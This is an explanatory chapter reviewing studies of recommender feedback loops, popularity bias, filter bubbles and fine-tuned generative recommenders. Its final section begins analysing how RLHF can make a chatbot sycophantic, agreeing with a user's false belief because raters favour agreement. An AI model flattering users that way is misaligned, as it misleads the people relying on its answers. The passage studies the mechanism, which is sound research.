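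People's tastes can change too. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) use *echo chamber* for a change in a person's interests and *filter bubble* for a narrow selection by the system. In their simulation, a person's interest in a kind of item rises a little with each click and falls each time such an item is shown but not clicked. For some items the effect is reversed. If the system keeps showing the same items, interest drifts to an extreme. This happens slowly even when the system recommends at random. It happens much faster with an accurate recommender, which favours items that people already like. A steady supply of new items can prevent the drift, since the system can then limit how often it shows each one. These results follow from the assumption that exposure reinforces interest, which Jiang and colleagues did not test on real people.

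Mansoury and colleagues started with a million real film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users and ran the loop for 20 rounds. The popularity of the recommended films rose steadily under all three algorithms they tried, and most steeply under BPR, the training method from the previous section.

In a larger comparison, *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) ran eight personalised algorithms on four data sets for 50 rounds. In every round, each simulated user picked one item at random from a list of 30. Because users picked at random, their choices added no bias, and any growth in concentration had to come from the lists. Concentration grew in almost every case, but at very different rates. One exception was a neural model on the smallest data set, which became steadily more diverse.

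### Two simulated years on Amazon and Last.fm

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) varied the *adoption rate*, which is the probability that a user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently. They tested rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Users who chose independently picked from a pool in which 40% of the items were popular with everyone, 40% were the user's own past favourites and 20% were unfamiliar.

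The simulation began with real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and real listening by 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. It then ran for two years with each of eight recommenders, which retrained at the end of every month.

On Amazon, purchases across all customers were generally more concentrated when adoption was higher. The difference was largest with SpectralCF, a graph-based recommender. At the end of the two years, the collective Gini coefficient was 0.71 if nobody had followed the recommendations and 0.95 if everyone always had. In a sample of products, the most popular one, coffee, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2. All the others sold less, one of them by 86%.

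ItemKNN, a simpler method that recommends items resembling those a person has already bought, raised concentration much less and directed some purchases to niche products. Effects were generally milder on Last.fm, where the average overlap between two users' histories rose by at most about 15% between no adoption and full adoption. On Amazon, it more than doubled under three of the recommenders. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the difference to Last.fm's larger catalogue, in which people's histories overlap less to begin with.

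Each person's individual Gini coefficient, which is high when someone consumes a few items often and the others rarely, rose throughout the two years at every adoption rate in both data sets. People who relied more on recommendations started with more evenly spread consumption, but it became less even over time, much as it did for everyone else.

### The diversity paradox

Many researchers have found that recommenders make each person's consumption more diverse but make consumption across all users less diverse, a pattern called the *diversity paradox*. Mauro and colleagues found it in simulations of people choosing places to visit in New York and Tokyo. Each person went to a wider variety of places, but the additional visits were mostly to places already popular.

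Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the individual half of the paradox is largely an artefact of comparing different adoption rates at a single moment. If we follow the same simulated people over time, their diversity falls.

That reading of their own results seems too strong to me, because the two comparisons measure different things. Comparing adoption rates shows the effect of relying on recommendations, and on Last.fm, people with high adoption still had more evenly spread listening after two years than people with low adoption. Following one group over time shows whether its listening is becoming less even, whatever the cause. The tested rates include zero, so recommendations cannot be the whole cause. Independent choosers in the simulation often return to old favourites, which would narrow their consumption without any recommender. The measure may also contribute, because someone who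 has played ten artists once each has a Gini coefficient of 0, which can only rise as repeat plays accumulate unevenly.

An individual Gini coefficient also doesn't measure how many items a person tries. Someone who splits their plays equally between two artists has a lower coefficient than someone who plays fifty artists unevenly. Under SpectralCF on Last.fm, individual diversity appeared to rise because people spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

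To isolate the effect of retraining, we need two runs that are identical except that in one of them the recommender never retrains.

### Restaurants in four American cities

In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an algorithm that recommended where to go on each trip for food. One retrained every week on the previous four months of visits, and the other trained once at the start. They used phone location records to simulate about three years of visits by 4,000 residents in each of the Boston, San Francisco and Detroit areas and 8,000 in the Chicago area. The residents kept their real schedules, and the algorithm could recommend only places within a realistic distance that were not already full.

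With retraining, 21% to 71% of food venues had no visits from the simulated residents over a three-month period near the end of the simulation, depending on the algorithm and the city. Without it, the range was 5% to 30%. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited venues under every algorithm in every city.

These figures are not forecasts of closures, because the simulated residents were a small sample of each city's population and, in the main setting, followed the recommendations on every food trip. A venue with no visits for four months disappeared from the training data, so the algorithm stopped recommending it, and nobody could rediscover it by walking past. Real customers would bring some of these venues back.

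Weng and colleagues also measured income segregation on a scale from 0 (equal time around each of four income groups) to 1 (time around only one group). They inferred each person's income from the neighbourhood where they lived. The table gives the results for Boston with retraining. Accuracy measures how well each algorithm predicted real visits before the simulation began.

| Algorithm | What it recommends | Accuracy | Segregation | Unvisited venues |
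|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The person's own most-visited places | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
| ItemKNN | Places with many of the same visitors as the person's usual ones | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
| UserKNN | Places popular with similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
| Markov | Places people commonly go to next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |
| Real visits | – | – | 0.291 | – |

UR-POI predicted best because people tend to return to familiar places, but it left them more segregated than in reality. Retraining caused about three quarters of that increase across the four cities. Under UserKNN and Markov, retraining reduced segregation further below its real level. These algorithms brought people with different incomes together by sending them to the same, narrower range of places, leaving many other venues empty.

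A company that chose among these four algorithms by accuracy alone would pick the most segregating one in every city. Switching to ItemKNN would lower accuracy by 4% to 5%, but it would also reduce both segregation and the number of unvisited venues.

### Experiments on real platforms

The largest experiment, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the starting version of the recommender, while the other got each improvement as engineers released it. All the researchers worked at Netflix.

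The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of each title's share of the total. With two titles, a 90 to 10 split scores 0.82 and an even split scores 0.5. With the improved recommender, the index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. The top 5% of titles lost share, mostly to the next 45%, and the bottom half hardly changed. Subscribers also played 1.2% more distinct titles each, so the range of titles played widened slightly both for individuals and across all subscribers.

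Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests popular titles when it has too little data to judge whether someone would prefer another. A better algorithm can learn more from the same data, so it does this less often. Moderately popular titles benefit most because they have enough viewers to learn from, whereas the least popular have too few. But the test compares newer algorithms with older ones, not a retrained recommender with a frozen copy of itself, so we can't use it to measure how much the feedback loop had already narrowed viewing or would have narrowed it if the algorithm had stayed the same.

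Personalisation at Spotify had opposite effects on the two ranges. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed a two-week experiment with 852,937 paying users who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age group, gender and country.

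The personalised shelf increased podcast streams by 28.9%. Individual listening was narrower on average, with category entropy 11.5% lower among people who streamed at least one podcast. Listening across the whole audience was broader, as differences between people's listening rose by 6% and the Gini coefficient across the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

The individual result is less certain. The personalised shelf led more people to try podcasts, so the two groups of streamers were not directly comparable. Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have streamed in either group and still found a fall in entropy, but they could not tell how much of the fall came from the way Spotify labels podcasts. Each stream of a show with four category labels counts as a quarter of a stream in each category, so someone who plays only that show seems to have more diverse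 tastes than someone who plays only a show with one label.

The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. A short spell of personalisation may not change habits, but the decline could also be because Spotify promoted podcasts much less after the test and later gave everyone the personalised shelf. Spotify did not update the recommendations during the two weeks, so the experiment measures one round of personalisation without a feedback loop.

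Retail experiments come closer to the diversity paradox. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which a new recommender left individual diversity unchanged or raised it, while diversity across customers fell. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes the same pattern for two algorithms that learn from other customers' behaviour. It also reports that such algorithms increased the diversity of the products people viewed but did not significantly change the diversity of what they bought.

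The Spotify and retail experiments seem to disagree about diversity across all users because they used different comparison groups. Spotify compared personalised recommendations with lists of popular podcasts, which concentrate listening by design, so almost any personalised system would look diverse next to them. The retail experiment tested the introduction of a recommender where customers had previously found products in other ways. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because their Spotify study counted categories while the retail researchers counted products. That can't explain the disagreement about diversity across all users, because the Spotify Gini coefficient also counts individual podcasts, and it fell.

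The evidence on news in these sources is second-hand. Holtz and colleagues report that Claussen and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment on a news site and found that personalisation made each reader's consumption less diverse, including in parts of the site that were not personalised.

Logs cover longer periods than experiments, but they are harder to interpret. According to Jiang and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that the films MovieLens recommended to people became less diverse over time, as did the films those people engaged with. Holtz and colleagues summarise a study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues (2020), which found that users listened to more diverse music when they chose it themselves than when algorithms chose it. Users whose listening became more diverse did so by moving away from algorithmic recommendations. The Spotify findings are consistent with recommendations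 narrowing what people hear, but people who want more variety may simply search for it themselves.

### Political filter bubbles

Outside recommender research, "filter bubble" usually means the worry that personalised feeds hide opposing political views. The evidence for this is weaker than the phrase's popularity suggests. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues that found no short-term effect on political attitudes. They also cite a 2020 audit of YouTube by Ribeiro and colleagues that found chains of recommendations increased exposure to extreme content.

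The two findings are compatible, since people can see different material without changing their minds. A null result for attitudes is good evidence against quick persuasion, but it doesn't show that the feeds were balanced. A short experiment could also miss an effect that builds up over years.

People also narrow their own reading. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who found that users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. The two influences are harder to separate if the algorithm learned from those users' earlier choices, and those choices depended on what it had shown them. Jiang and colleagues also describe a study by Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), who found that online services were associated with greater political distance between users, but also with more exposure to the side each user liked less. Polarisation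 can therefore increase without the sealed-off feeds that the filter-bubble account predicts.

### Who loses most

Users with unusual tastes do worst in the simulations. Chaney and colleagues found that the users who got the least enjoyment relative to an ideal recommender were generally those whose choices had moved closest to someone else's. As the previous section explained, a model with limited capacity represents common tastes first. Its recommendations then steer everyone else towards those tastes.

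Being in a minority can be enough to make a group's recorded tastes drift toward the majority's. Women made up 28% of the users in Mansoury and colleagues' data and gave a quarter of the ratings. Over 20 rounds of simulation, the mix of film genres in women's profiles changed more than the mix in men's. It came to resemble the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. The simulation changed only the recorded profiles, but a real recommender would treat them as evidence of what women want.

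In the restaurant study, people from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods were already the most segregated, and UR-POI raised their segregation score in Boston from 0.360 to 0.413. Venues in quiet neighbourhoods lost the most. The odds that a venue went unvisited were 48% lower in a neighbourhood one standard deviation busier than another. Neighbourhood income mattered much less once Weng and colleagues had accounted for how busy the neighbourhood was, with a difference of about 8% in the odds.

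The field evidence on small creators is less bleak. Less popular podcasts gained listeners when Spotify replaced its lists of popular shows with personalised ones. Netflix's improvements had little effect, good or bad, on the least popular half of its catalogue. Both experiments used another recommender or a popularity list as the comparison, so neither shows how small creators would have done without one.

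### Why simulations and experiments disagree

The simulations leave out much of what could interrupt a feedback loop. Simulated users accept recommendations at a fixed rate, and in some cases always. In Holzleitner and colleagues' study, users rated nearly everything they picked at around four stars out of five, so the ratings didn't show when a recommendation was poor. Real people ignore bad suggestions, search for things themselves and hear about other items from friends.

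Most of these simulations also have a fixed catalogue. New releases could weaken the feedback loop by taking attention from established hits, though Chaney and colleagues added ten new items each round and users still became more alike. Each simulated service also keeps the same algorithm throughout, while engineers at real companies keep changing theirs. The Netflix result suggests that such changes can reduce concentration, at least when the company already has a good recommender and plenty of data.

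Experiments observe real behaviour, but only for two weeks or 60 days, and loop effects may take longer to build up. Experiments can also understate the effect if both groups' models train on the same click log. For example, if one group's recommender concentrates attention on a few hits, training on those clicks will make the other group's recommendations more concentrated too, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups.

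A direct test would divide users into three groups with separate logs and run for many months. One group's model would be retrained on that group's clicks, and the second group's model would stay frozen. Because the frozen model would become outdated as tastes and catalogues changed, the third group's model would be retrained on reactions to randomly chosen items. Random recommendations reduce engagement, and outsiders cannot run such a test without a platform's cooperation. The European Union published rules for giving approved researchers access to platform data only in July 2025. When Mauro and colleagues wrote their paper, no researchers outside the platforms had yet run an experiment on the platforms' effects.

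## Does fine-tuning a language model to recommend make popularity bias worse?

The recommenders described so far score a list of candidates. A *generative recommender* instead writes out the title or code of the next item. A service can prompt an ordinary language model to suggest items based on a person's history, or it can fine-tune the model on the service's logs. Prompted models have sometimes shown less popularity bias than conventional recommenders. Fine-tuning introduces the logs' skew toward popular items, and some common training and decoding methods can amplify it, but the measured effect varies a lot between studies.

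### Prompting without fine-tuning

Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, told four language models, without fine-tuning them, which films a MovieLens user had watched and asked for ten more. They measured a film's popularity by its number of ratings. Their score is the average logarithm of popularity for the recommended films minus the same average for the films the user had watched. The logarithm keeps a few blockbusters from dominating the average. A score of zero means that the recommended films are as popular, by this measure, as the ones the user had watched.

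| Recommender | Popularity bias | Hit rate, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 1.46 | 1.4% |
| ItemKNN (films similar to those watched) | 0.96 | 28.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 6.7% |
| UserKNN (films that similar users watched) | 0.63 | 41.1% |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 5.4% |
| Random films | −4.02 | 0.1% |

A typical film recommended by Claude 2.1 had about 1.5 times as many ratings as a typical film in the user's history, compared with about 1.9 times as many for UserKNN, the least biased conventional method.

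The prompted models were also far less accurate, and low bias is easy to achieve without accuracy, as the random films show. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the language models, because UserKNN and ItemKNN were trained on everyone's ratings, while each language model was given only one person's history and no list of the films in the data set. When Lichtenberg and colleagues asked GPT-4 for niche films, its bias fell to −0.97 and its hit rate to 0.5%, though some of its suggestions may have been good films missing from the data set.

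All four models are several generations old. In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, Ishihara (2026) describes the research on this question as mixed, with results that depend on the task, model and prompt.

### Two ways to fine-tune on a log

In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads a person's history and learns to give a high probability to the item that person chose next. Its average error is lowest when its probability for each item equals the share of people with that history who chose it. A model that reaches this minimum therefore reproduces the skew toward popular items in its training data.

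Some developers then add direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from the first section that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A click log has no such pairs, so developers construct them, as in the BPR method from the second section. The preferred item is one the person chose, and the rejected item is usually another item picked at random. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked out in *SPRec* what the ideal model learns from such pairs.

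Let $p$ be an item's share of the winners and $q$ its share of the losers. Among the pairs that set item A against item B, A wins in proportion to $p_A q_B$ and B wins in proportion to $p_B q_A$. The odds that A wins are therefore

$$\frac{p_A\,q_B}{p_B\,q_A} = \frac{p_A/q_A}{p_B/q_B}$$

The Bradley-Terry model sets these odds equal to $e^{r_A - r_B}$, so the scores that fit the pairs best make $e^{r}$ proportional to $p/q$. Putting this into the first section's formula for the tuned model gives

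$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose people chose the three items in a catalogue 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and each item was the loser equally often. The table shows how often the ideal model would recommend each item.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the log | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60% | 30% | 10% |
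| DPO, even reference model, β = 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| DPO, even reference model, β = 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| DPO, even reference model, β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning, β = 0.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% |

With β = 0.5 and an even reference model, DPO squares each item's share and rescales the results, the same rule that pushed item B out of the feedback loop in the previous section. Gao and colleagues note that β is normally between 0 and 1, so the exponent is greater than 1 and the skew grows.

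They attribute the sharpening to DPO's type of penalty, which favours the peaks of a distribution. But the formula gives no sharpening when β is 1 and the reference model gives every item equal probability, so the size of β must matter too. The reference model also matters because it has usually had supervised fine-tuning, so it already contains the skew before DPO adds it again. The last row of the table shows the result.

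The choice of losers can cancel the effect. If every item, popular or not, appears as often among the losers as among the winners, $p/q$ is always 1 and the model stays at its reference. Gao and colleagues' remedy, which uses the model's recommendations as the losers, relies on a similar idea.

### Tests with and without a user's history

Gao and colleagues first tested DPO on a small language model given no information about the user. They sampled 100 items, sorted them into five groups by popularity, and compared the model's recommendations before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning moved the recommendations slightly towards the most popular group. DPO with random losers moved nearly all recommendations into that group, as the formula predicts.

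The results differed when the model could see each user's history. The table gives the share of each model's recommendations that went to its three most recommended items. DMPO and SDPO are published versions of DPO that compare each winner with several random losers. The last two rows come from a separate test, which compared extra supervised training with alternating between supervised training and DPO.

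| | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) | Amazon (CDs) | Steam (games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.6% | 31.7% | 26.0% | 39.1% |
| DMPO | 25.6% | 33.1% | 17.4% | 29.9% |
| SDPO | 24.5% | 32.7% | 21.2% | 35.1% |
| Extra supervised training | 27.1% | 29.7% | 23.6% | 39.1% |
| Alternating with DPO, random losers | 22.2% | 33.8% | 25.4% | 25.3% |

DPO raised concentration a little on Goodreads, lowered it a lot on Steam and had no consistent effect overall. This does not contradict the formula, which applies separately to each history $x$. Suppose half of a service's users choose A over B 60% of the time, and the other half choose B over A 60% of the time. Sharpening each group's preference would give A to the first half and B to the second, so each item would still get half of the exposure. DPO narrows the range of items recommended across all users only if the same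 items are the favourites for most histories. When the model has no history to use, it ranks items the same way for every user.

The formula also describes a perfectly trained model with unlimited data. A real log usually contains only one next choice for any exact history, so the model has to estimate the shares from similar people. Training may also stop well before the model reaches the ideal.

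Supervised fine-tuning looks worse in these tests than it would in the ideal case. On Steam, three games took 39% of the recommendations. On Goodreads, the model recommended only 14 different books for every 100 requests. Gao and colleagues don't report the top three items' share of the logs, so we can't tell how much of this concentration is amplification. Some of it probably is, because always taking the model's top choice amplifies a skew (see the second section).

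### Items as codes

Titles are awkward for a language model to write because they can be long, ambiguous or misspelt. Many generative recommenders instead give each item a *semantic ID*, a short code that the model learns to write in place of the title. To make the codes, another model first turns each item's description into a vector. The first part of the code is the number of the closest vector in a table of standard vectors, often 256 of them. The procedure subtracts that closest vector, matches the remainder against a second table, and repeats this three or four times. Similar items tend to share the early parts of their codes. For example, a guitar string might be 12-7-201 and a similar string 12-7-88, while a trumpet mute might start with a different number.

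The recommender writes the code one part, or *token*, at a time. Its probability for the whole item is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so small biases at each step can multiply into a large one. In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse the steps at which a popular item's token competes with a rare item's. If the model overstates the odds in favour of the popular item by a factor of at least $\gamma$ at each of $z$ such steps, it overstates the odds for the whole item by a factor of at least $\gamma^z$. For example, if $\gamma$ is 1.5 and there are three such steps, $\gamma^z$ is about 3.4.

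Their explanation for the bias at each step is that training raises the probability of the correct token and lowers all the others. A token that appears mainly in the codes of rare items is seldom correct, so nearly every training update lowers its probability. This is true, but their approximation leaves out the few updates that raise it. Those updates are larger, and in a fully trained model the increases and decreases balance when the token's probability matches its frequency in the log. Supervised training alone therefore does not make $\gamma$ greater than 1. A value above 1 must have another cause, such as training that stops early or a model with too little capacity.

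Their own experiments give only limited support to the idea that bias builds up with code length. Lengthening the codes for musical instruments and accessories from four tokens to six barely changed the average popularity of the top ten recommendations, which rose from 268 to 270. This could still fit their theory if the codes had already separated popular items from rare ones before the extra tokens.

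Yin and colleagues also report that the most popular 20% of items filled more than 97% of the recommendations from three leading systems. One system recommended popular items 24,212 times and other items 560 times. These counts add up to the number of users in the data, so they seem to cover only one recommendation per user. Yin and colleagues do not give the popular items' share of the log, so these figures show that the recommendations were heavily concentrated on popular items, but not whether the systems amplified the popularity bias already in the log.

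Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking*, compare a model's output with real choices and report that it amplified popularity bias by an average of 246%. They sorted tokens into groups by popularity and compared how often the most popular group appeared in the model's output and in the test data. The amplification was 160% for the first token, 200% for the second, 300% for the third and 325% for the fourth, which average to 246%. These results come from one data set, Amazon's video games. The wording leaves it unclear whether the most popular group's share rose *by* 246%, to about three and a half times its level in the test data, or *to* 246% of that level.

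Either way, the figure is for tokens, and many items share a token, so doubling a token's share does not mean that any particular item gets twice the exposure. For items, Liu, Lin and colleagues report that the five most recommended games filled 23% of the places in the model's top-five lists, but they do not give those games' share of the test data.

The rise from the first token to the fourth may not come from bias building up as the model writes. In their fuller comparison of tokens, the researchers gave the model the correct earlier tokens before it wrote each new one, so mistakes could not carry over. If they also did this for the 246% figure, the later tokens must be harder to predict without bias for some other reason. They suggest that the model needs a more detailed understanding of the user's tastes to choose between similar items, and that it falls back on common tokens when it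 lacks that understanding.

### Choosing which titles to show

To produce a list of recommendations, a model that writes titles usually uses *beam search*, because it has too many possible outputs to check them all. Beam search builds several candidates at once, one token at a time, and keeps only the most probable at each step. Longer titles tend to have lower probabilities just because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Many systems compensate by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, which is called *length normalisation*.

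Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding Matters* that this compensation goes wrong when part of a title is predictable. In most film catalogues, the word "Rings" is nearly certain after "The Lord of the". Such a token adds to the title's length but barely lowers the title's probability, so the title gets compensation it does not need.

Suppose one title has three tokens and a probability of 0.2, while another has six tokens and a probability of 0.1 because its last three are almost certain. Their log probabilities are −1.61 and −2.30, so the first title should rank higher. Dividing each by the number of tokens gives −0.54 and −0.38, so the second title ranks first even though it is half as likely.

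This bias favours predictable titles, which are not always popular ones. It could add to popularity bias where the predictable titles belong to well-known series, but Bao and colleagues did not test that. When they removed length normalisation from their own system, the share of users who got a correct recommendation in their top ten rose from 6.6% to 7.7% for video games and was almost unchanged for books.

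Beam search also tends to fill a list with very similar items, because titles that begin alike get similar scores. For example, it could recommend both a PlayStation 3 and a PlayStation 4 to someone who might want a games console. Bao and colleagues found that a fine-tuned language model's lists contained more similar titles and fewer categories than those of SASRec, a conventional recommender. The language model's recommendations also resembled the person's past purchases more closely. This narrows what each person sees, even if popular items get the same total exposure.

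### Headlines at a Japanese newspaper

Ishihara studied a model that writes headlines in full, using about 20 million reading sessions from January 2023 on the website of *Nikkei*, a Japanese business newspaper. The model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Ishihara fine-tuned to continue each session with the title of the next article. Ishihara then gave it 193,815 titles, one at a time, and recorded its most probable continuation of each. For comparison, Ishihara also recorded the article that readers had most often opened next after each title.

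| | Readers' most common next article | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Different titles | 101,026 | 20,689 |
| Entropy | 9.15 | 7.17 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.900 | 0.907 |
| Similarity of meaning (−1 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The model produced about a fifth as many titles. Entropy also fell. If Ishihara measured it in bits, the fall is equivalent to having about a quarter as many equally common titles, and in other units the reduction would be larger. The Gini coefficient hardly changed, but it probably covers only the titles that appear in each column. Counting the roughly 80,000 missing titles as having no exposure would put the model's coefficient at about 0.98.

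Some of this loss would occur even with an ideal model. Many articles had few readers, so the "most common" next article after one of them may be a single reader's unusual choice. A model that sensibly ignored such choices would suggest more typical articles and so produce fewer different titles. Still, the size of the gap and the individual outputs suggest a real problem. The model wrote the same headline after an article about Chinese New Year travel as it did after one about job cuts at Twitter. The headline was about whether our decisions are really our own, had a garbled ending, and appeared 25,840 times in the model's output.

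Ishihara's explanation is memorisation. Language models are more likely to repeat text exactly if it occurs many times in their training data, and a popular headline appears there each time someone opens the article. The model memorises the headline and then generates it after many different articles. This would be a source of popularity bias that conventional recommenders lack, since they don't generate titles.

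The evidence is consistent with this but fairly weak. Ishihara measured memorisation by how closely the model's output matched the readers' most common next title. Titles that appeared more often in the logs had closer matches (correlations of 0.30 and 0.33 on two measures), and titles with closer matches appeared more often in the output (0.20 and 0.31). The strongest correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. A model could also produce the same pattern without memorising anything. If it wrote the same popular headline after every article, it would match whenever that headline was the most common next title, and popular headlines are the most common next title more often.

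To test the explanation, Ishihara trained a second model on sessions in which no target title appeared twice. This model wrote 39,479 different titles, nearly double the original number, and matched the readers' choices much less closely. But removing the repeats had also cut the training data to about a hundredth. Exactly correct predictions fell from 2,461 to 81, and the titles became more similar in meaning, with a score of 0.47. Neither model had to write the title of a real article, so some of the new variety may be garbled text.

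A fair test would have compared this model with one trained on an equally small random sample that kept the repeats. Ishihara could not run it because the original logs were no longer available.

### Fifteen rounds with simulated shoppers

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about generative recommenders. They built a simulation called RecLoop from Amazon purchase data, with about 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender showed every shopper five products, a language model acting as the shopper picked one, and the recommender was retrained on the log with the new picks added.

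They compared two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec, which generate semantic IDs. They used only supervised fine-tuning for OneRec, so the results do not show the effect of DPO. The overlap between two shoppers' lists is the number of products on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| | Gini, toys, first to last round | Overlap, toys, last round | Overlap, office, last round |
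|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.050 | 0.223 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.037 | 0.138 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.014 | 0.108 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.057 | 0.064 |

By the end, two shoppers' lists of five office products had almost two products in common under SASRec and fewer than one under OneRec. Each shopper's range of categories also tended to shrink more slowly under the generative recommenders, and in one case, OneRec's recommendations for toys, it grew.

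The results for toys are less favourable than the paper's overall conclusion. OneRec ended with the most overlap between shoppers. The Gini coefficient rose less for both generative recommenders, but it started at 0.90 or more and had little room to rise. Mamba4Rec was still the least concentrated of the four after 15 rounds. For office products, all four ended with Gini coefficients between 0.97 and 0.99, and OneRec's was the lowest.

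Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. They also did not check the simulated shoppers against real behaviour.

Yang and colleagues also looked for narrowing within the codes by calculating the entropy of the tokens at each position in each shopper's list, then averaging over all shoppers. With TIGER on office products, entropy fell by 54% for the first token, 40% for the second and 13% for the third. The ten most common first tokens rose from 27% to 87% of recommendations. They conclude that the feedback loop steers shoppers into fewer broad regions of the catalogue but preserves variety within each region.

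This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Liu, Lin and colleagues that bias is worst in the later tokens. They compared a trained model's output with real choices, while Yang and colleagues measured change over 15 rounds of retraining. Part of the apparent variety within regions in Yang and colleagues' measure also comes from the way the codes work. If five different products on one list share their first two tokens, their third and last tokens must differ, unless two products have the same code.

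The results depended on how the codes were made, but neither method always preserved more variety. Yang and colleagues compared codes based on product descriptions with codes based on which products the same people buy. Purchase-based codes can carry popularity into the catalogue's structure, because products that sell well together get similar codes. For office products, TIGER lost more variety in its final tokens with purchase-based codes, but OneRec performed about the same with either kind. For toys, OneRec kept more variety in its later tokens with purchase-based codes.

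Larger models kept more of the catalogue in use. In the toys simulation, the version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters was still using 233 of the 256 possible final tokens after 15 rounds, while the version with half a billion used 70. The difference was smaller for office products. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern without a feedback loop. Increasing the size of a generative recommender from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters reduced the average popularity of its top ten recommendations by a third, from 404 to 269. They stress that the larger model was still biased. Its hit rate was 11.7% overall but only 0.9% for the less popular items.

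These results fit the argument from the second section that a model with limited capacity learns the most common choices first. They also suggest that some of the bias in published tests comes from using small models. Gao and colleagues used a model with one billion parameters, and Liu, Lin and colleagues used one with half a billion.

### Reconciling the news and shopping results

Ishihara compared a model's output with its training log after one round of training. Yang and colleagues compared several recommenders with one another over 15 rounds. Both studies could be right if a generative recommender is highly concentrated from the start and then changes little, as happened in the toys simulation. Most of the narrowing would then happen as soon as a service switched to such a recommender.

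The form of the output may also matter. The *Nikkei* model wrote headlines in ordinary Japanese, so it could memorise a popular one word for word. TIGER and OneRec output codes, and a popular code can raise the exposure of a group of similar products. Ishihara notes that the character-by-character measures of memorisation do not apply to codes, and it is still unknown whether models memorise popular codes in the same way.

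The amount of information about each person probably matters as well. In the *Nikkei* test, the model received only one article title, so everyone who had just read that article would get the same recommendation. DPO also had its strongest effect when the model had no history. The Netflix researchers in the previous section proposed that recommenders fall back on popular titles when they have too little information about someone, and the same may be true of language models. But a purchase history is not enough to prevent this. Yin and colleagues' models had each shopper's history, averaging about eight purchases, and still chose almost entirely from the most popular fifth of the catalogue.

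## How does a bias in human ratings become a bias in a chatbot?

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. A chatbot can correct the mistake or agree with it. If the people who rate such answers lean towards agreement, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training against those scores can make the chatbot agree more often. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this happens. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the four-step sequence in the first section.)

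### From reward to behaviour

We take the reward model as given for now. In the first section's formula, tuning multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities. Shapira and colleagues' β is the reciprocal of ours, so we have converted the formulas below.

Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Preference tuning then changes the share of agreeing answers by

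$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathrm{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

with the covariance and the average both taken over the reference model's answers. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore spreads if agreeing answers take up more than their share of the reference model's high-scoring answers. The same formula works for any other trait, such as politeness.

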